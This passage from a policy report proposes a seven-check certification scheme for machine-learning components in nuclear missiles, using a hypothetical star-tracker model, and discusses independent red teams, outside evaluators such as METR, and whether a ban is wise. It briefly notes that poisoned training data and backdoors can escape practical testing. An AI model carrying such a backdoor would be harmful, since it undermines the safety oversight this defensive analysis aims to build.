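| 2. Effect on critical signals | Existing Air Force rule; ranking is synthesis | Nobody can trace where its output goes |
| 3. Origin of data, model and chips | Existing rule for source code; synthesis for the rest | Missing records, or training that testers can't repeat |
| 4. Independent tests with hidden cases | Existing rule; published proposal for red teams and tired operators | More silent errors than the limit allows |
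| 5. Trial without authority | Published proposal in aviation; synthesis for missiles | A serious error that ground tests did not predict |
| 6. Certificate with expiry date and retest triggers | Existing rule for changes; published proposal for expiry of AI agents' test results | Renewal tests failed or not done |
| 7. Monitoring and power to withdraw | Published proposal for AI agents; synthesis for missiles | No way to notice a decline, or no working fallback |

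The people who want the component should have to prove that it is safe. An expert panel took this position on weapon systems in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), asking for proof that a system is safe rather than accepting a lack of evidence that it is unsafe.

Some uses don't need all seven checks in full. The agent that searches Minuteman III maintenance records would rank low at the second check, so a modest test of its answers might be enough. A fault classifier in the equipment that tests critical circuits would need the whole sequence.

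### How would the star model do?

The hypothetical star model would probably fail the first check, because engineers already have conventional star trackers and the missile's camera would be above the clouds and city lights. To pass, the developers would have to show realistic images on which a well-tuned conventional program fails often enough to matter. They might be able to do this if, for example, vibration blurs the stars.

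The model's rank depends on where its output goes. If the corrected position feeds the missile's navigation validation, the model affects a critical signal and belongs in the top rank. The reviewers could return the design and ask for a validation that uses only the inertial estimate. That would lower the model's rank without changing the model, but the validation would have to tolerate ordinary inertial drift. The Safety Center should assign the rank, because the office that wants the change currently writes the first analysis. The exemption for missiles with two navigation sources shouldn't excuse the model from the remaining checks.

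The star model should do well on origin because its developers can calculate the correct labels from a star catalogue, and testers can repeat the training with their own random numbers. It would fail if the developers had started from a published network whose owner refused to release the training data. Testers could check the processor by running the same images on chips from several batches and comparing the results with those from a reference computer. This would catch a defective batch but might miss deliberate tampering, so the programme would also need a record of who made and handled the chips.

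The verification organisation should fix the pass mark before it sees any results. For example, if the validation catches nine wrong positions out of ten, and the Safety Center allows the star model a tenth of the one-in-1,000 limit on false validation, or one in 10,000, then the model may give a silent wrong answer on at most one flight in 1,000. Showing that it meets this mark would take about 3,000 independent simulated flights without such an error.

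The testers also need new cases for every new version of the model. Otherwise a developer who hears only "pass" or "fail" can keep submitting until one version gets lucky. If each of ten unacceptable versions has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

Next, the Air Force could put the camera and model on test missiles and record the model's corrections without using them to steer. Engineers would then compare the corrections with the missile's path as measured by the test range. At three flights a year, a three-year trial would provide nine flights. Nine successes would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 28 percent, so the purpose of the trial is to find conditions missing from the simulator. If an unsimulated kind of glare caused the model to misidentify stars with high confidence on one flight,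 the model should return to the fourth check, even if it did well on the other eight.

The certificate should list the exact model, camera and processor, and the conditions the testers covered. A new camera, a retrained model or a new source of streaks in the sky would trigger a retest. An expiry date is useful because some changes happen too gradually to trigger a retest, and because a deadline forces somebody to act. The House Armed Services Committee panel complained that serious safety issues in the stockpile had gone unattended for at least a decade. An earlier review had found that engineers identified ways to improve weapon safety in 1973, but modifications did not begin until 1984.

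An expiry date could be dangerous if it disabled missiles during a crisis. The missile must therefore be able to fly without the star correction, and crews need a tested way to turn the correction off. If the missile is too inaccurate without the model, the Air Force can't in practice withdraw the model, and the component should fail the seventh check. Monitoring would mostly involve pulling a few cameras from silos each year, testing them on artificial stars, and studying recordings from test flights. A named official should have the power to withdraw the model from every missile without asking the office that bought it.

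### Choosing the vetters

| Body | What it could do best | Why it shouldn't act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Service safety offices | Decide on certification and withdrawal | They belong to the service that wants the weapon |
| Weapons laboratories | Challenge the design and analyse rare accidents | They also develop AI for weapons work |
| Test directorates | Test crews and equipment in realistic conditions | They see few missile flights and have lost staff |
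| Legislative auditors | Check that the other bodies did their work | They don't normally test software themselves |
| Cleared outside experts | Bring recent knowledge of machine learning | They depend on the military for access |

In 1990, the House Armed Services Committee panel found that the military service using an American nuclear weapon always chaired the two main groups concerned with that weapon's safety, and that most members of those groups usually reported to the same service. An officer who raised an awkward question might therefore be criticising a future boss's programme.

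The panel recommended a red team for each nuclear weapon system, run jointly by the Departments of Defense and Energy. Nobody who had helped develop the weapon could join. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design warheads, would each lead the review of the other's work. If the designers and the red team couldn't agree, the red team could take the dispute as high as the two Secretaries.

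This arrangement would suit a learned component well because laboratory staff understand very rare failures better than most AI specialists do and already work with nuclear secrets. But if a laboratory had built the star model or supplied its simulator, another laboratory would have to do the review.

The panel also wanted a small committee to advise both Secretaries. The Federal Register's *Renewal of the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2000) describes a later committee of this kind, with four to seven members. A similar committee today could include people who have trained and attacked neural networks. It would advise on the hardest cases and leave routine testing to full-time staff.

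Outside reviewers can be useful even if they can't veto a decision. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Energy Secretary, who both operates and regulates the country's defence nuclear facilities, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). The Air Force similarly both operates its missiles and certifies their software. The board's mission concerns facilities, so it couldn't simply take over vetting missiles, but it is a precedent for permanent outside scrutiny.

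Auditors would come later. GAO could check whether the testers were independent, whether certificates had expired and whether anyone had overruled a red team. It has already examined the Pentagon's nuclear oversight groups, after reviews in 2014 found problems with leadership, investment and morale.

The Safety Center should keep the final decision on certification, because someone has to be responsible for it and no other body on the list knows the rules as well. But the Center should not be able to certify a top-ranked learned component while a red team's objection is unresolved, unless the two Secretaries overrule the objection in writing and inform Congress.

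### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine models they would rather keep secret. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessments help confirm the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem.

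METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Even an honest evaluator in that position may find it hard to publish an unwelcome result.

This access is still a useful precedent for nuclear software, because it shows that outsiders can examine secret models and publish at least some of what they find. But METR's assessment of the four companies covered only one month, and the companies chose to take part. A missile contractor should not have that choice, so the government would have to require access to the model, training data and simulator in the contract. The evaluators at AI companies also mostly study large general-purpose models, which are so different from a star camera that the findings reveal little about one.

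METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A nuclear red team could usefully publish a similar statement, even if the rest of its report stayed secret. Congress and the public would then at least know whether the released summary was misleading.

### Delay, secrecy and scarce experts

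Nuclear officials are already worried about late programmes. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, describes their reaction to AI in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*: "We have a lot of other problems." They could see seven more checks as another source of delay for Sentinel.

The checks need not delay a missile that can fly without the learned component. Engineers can install the conventional system first and add the learned component if it passes. Delay is a stronger objection when the learned component would replace something that factories no longer make, because waiting could then leave missiles less reliable. The commander responsible should openly weigh that loss of reliability against the cost of a conventional replacement.

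Secrecy is a weaker objection, because outside experts can hold security clearances and don't have to publish what they see. The independent review that the Department of Defense (2014) received was based on visits to all the Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States and three sites in Europe. Still, each additional person who knows a secret could leak it, so the outside committee could see only the results and a sample of the tests, while the verification organisation kept the full set of hidden cases.

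The shortage of people is harder to solve. Williams observes that the builders of frontier AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research for this reason. Missile vetting needs both kinds of experts working together, because an AI researcher may not know why a lost safing command is so dangerous, and a missile engineer may not know how a network can pass a test by luck.

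The House Armed Services Committee panel faced a similar shortage in 1990 and suggested about a month of training for new officials with nuclear weapons responsibilities. It also wanted to let experts take temporary government posts and then return to their old jobs. That could help recruit AI specialists, but it conflicts with the spirit of the Air Force's three-year bar on verifiers joining the developer's programme. A reasonable compromise would let them return to their employers but bar them from working on anything they had reviewed.

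Vetters may also use AI. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board issued a directive on its own use of generative AI in December 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026). AI could help a small team read source code and generate unusual test images. The team shouldn't use the developer's model for this, since that model may share the component's blind spots.

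### Closed commercial models

Private companies now develop the most advanced AI, and they may refuse to reveal their training data or parameters. If testers can't examine where an embedded component came from, it fails the third check, and the programme has to train its own model or use conventional software. A star model is small enough for a government team to train.

Large language models for planning or intelligence are harder to vet, because the government may have no equivalent. A company could install its model on classified computers, as one did for the Aires Tide test vehicle, and let cleared evaluators test it there. This would keep secrets from the company and prevent it from changing the model without notice, but the evaluators still couldn't rule out poisoned training data. Such a model might be acceptable for drafting plans that staff can check against other sources, but it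 should not be the only route by which a warning reaches a commander.

Outside reviewers can examine a company's argument as well as its model. METR (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued about the danger of its models automating AI research. A military buyer could ask evaluators to examine a supplier's claim that its model is safe for a particular job.

### Should critical functions exclude learned components altogether?

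A ban is attractive because it needs no estimate of very small probabilities, and because a programme manager under pressure can't use a favourable test to argue for an exception. Researchers have also proved that some backdoors can escape any practical test. Lin (2025) argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning and that states should limit its nuclear uses. Lin does not reject all such uses, and sees benefits in maintenance, planning and helping people to oversee nuclear systems.

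Saltini and Pan object to relying on exclusions because a ban on certain kinds of AI doesn't guarantee that the remaining system is safe and may create a false sense of security. They want states to meet the same safety target whether their systems use "floppy disks or frontier AI". They are right that removing a neural network doesn't show that the software replacing it is safe. But a state can exclude learned components from some functions and also set a risk limit for the whole system, so this is more an argument against relying on a ban alone than against having one.

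The drawbacks of a ban also differ from one function to another. Codes and votes control the launch path, so we would lose almost nothing by excluding trained models there. The same is true of the command that makes a weapon safe. A total ban could sacrifice more in missile warning, where a model that filters out false tracks may give leaders better information. Allowing models there, but never as the only source of a warning, would avoid the worst danger and keep much of the benefit.

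A ban on "AI" is hard to word because engineers also fit the constants of conventional instruments to measured data, as when they calibrate a gyroscope, and nobody wants to prohibit that. The Air Force could avoid the problem by reading its existing traceability rule strictly. Software on the path of a critical signal would then have to consist of parts small enough for a reviewer to check against a stated safety requirement, which would allow a gyroscope constant but exclude a network with a million parameters.

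The star model would then be ineligible if its output could affect navigation validation. If it only helped to steer, within a fixed limit and with separate validation, the Air Force could let it continue through the sequence. Fail-safe reviewers could reconsider the exclusion every few years, and the best reason to relax it would be a method for working out what a network's parameters do.
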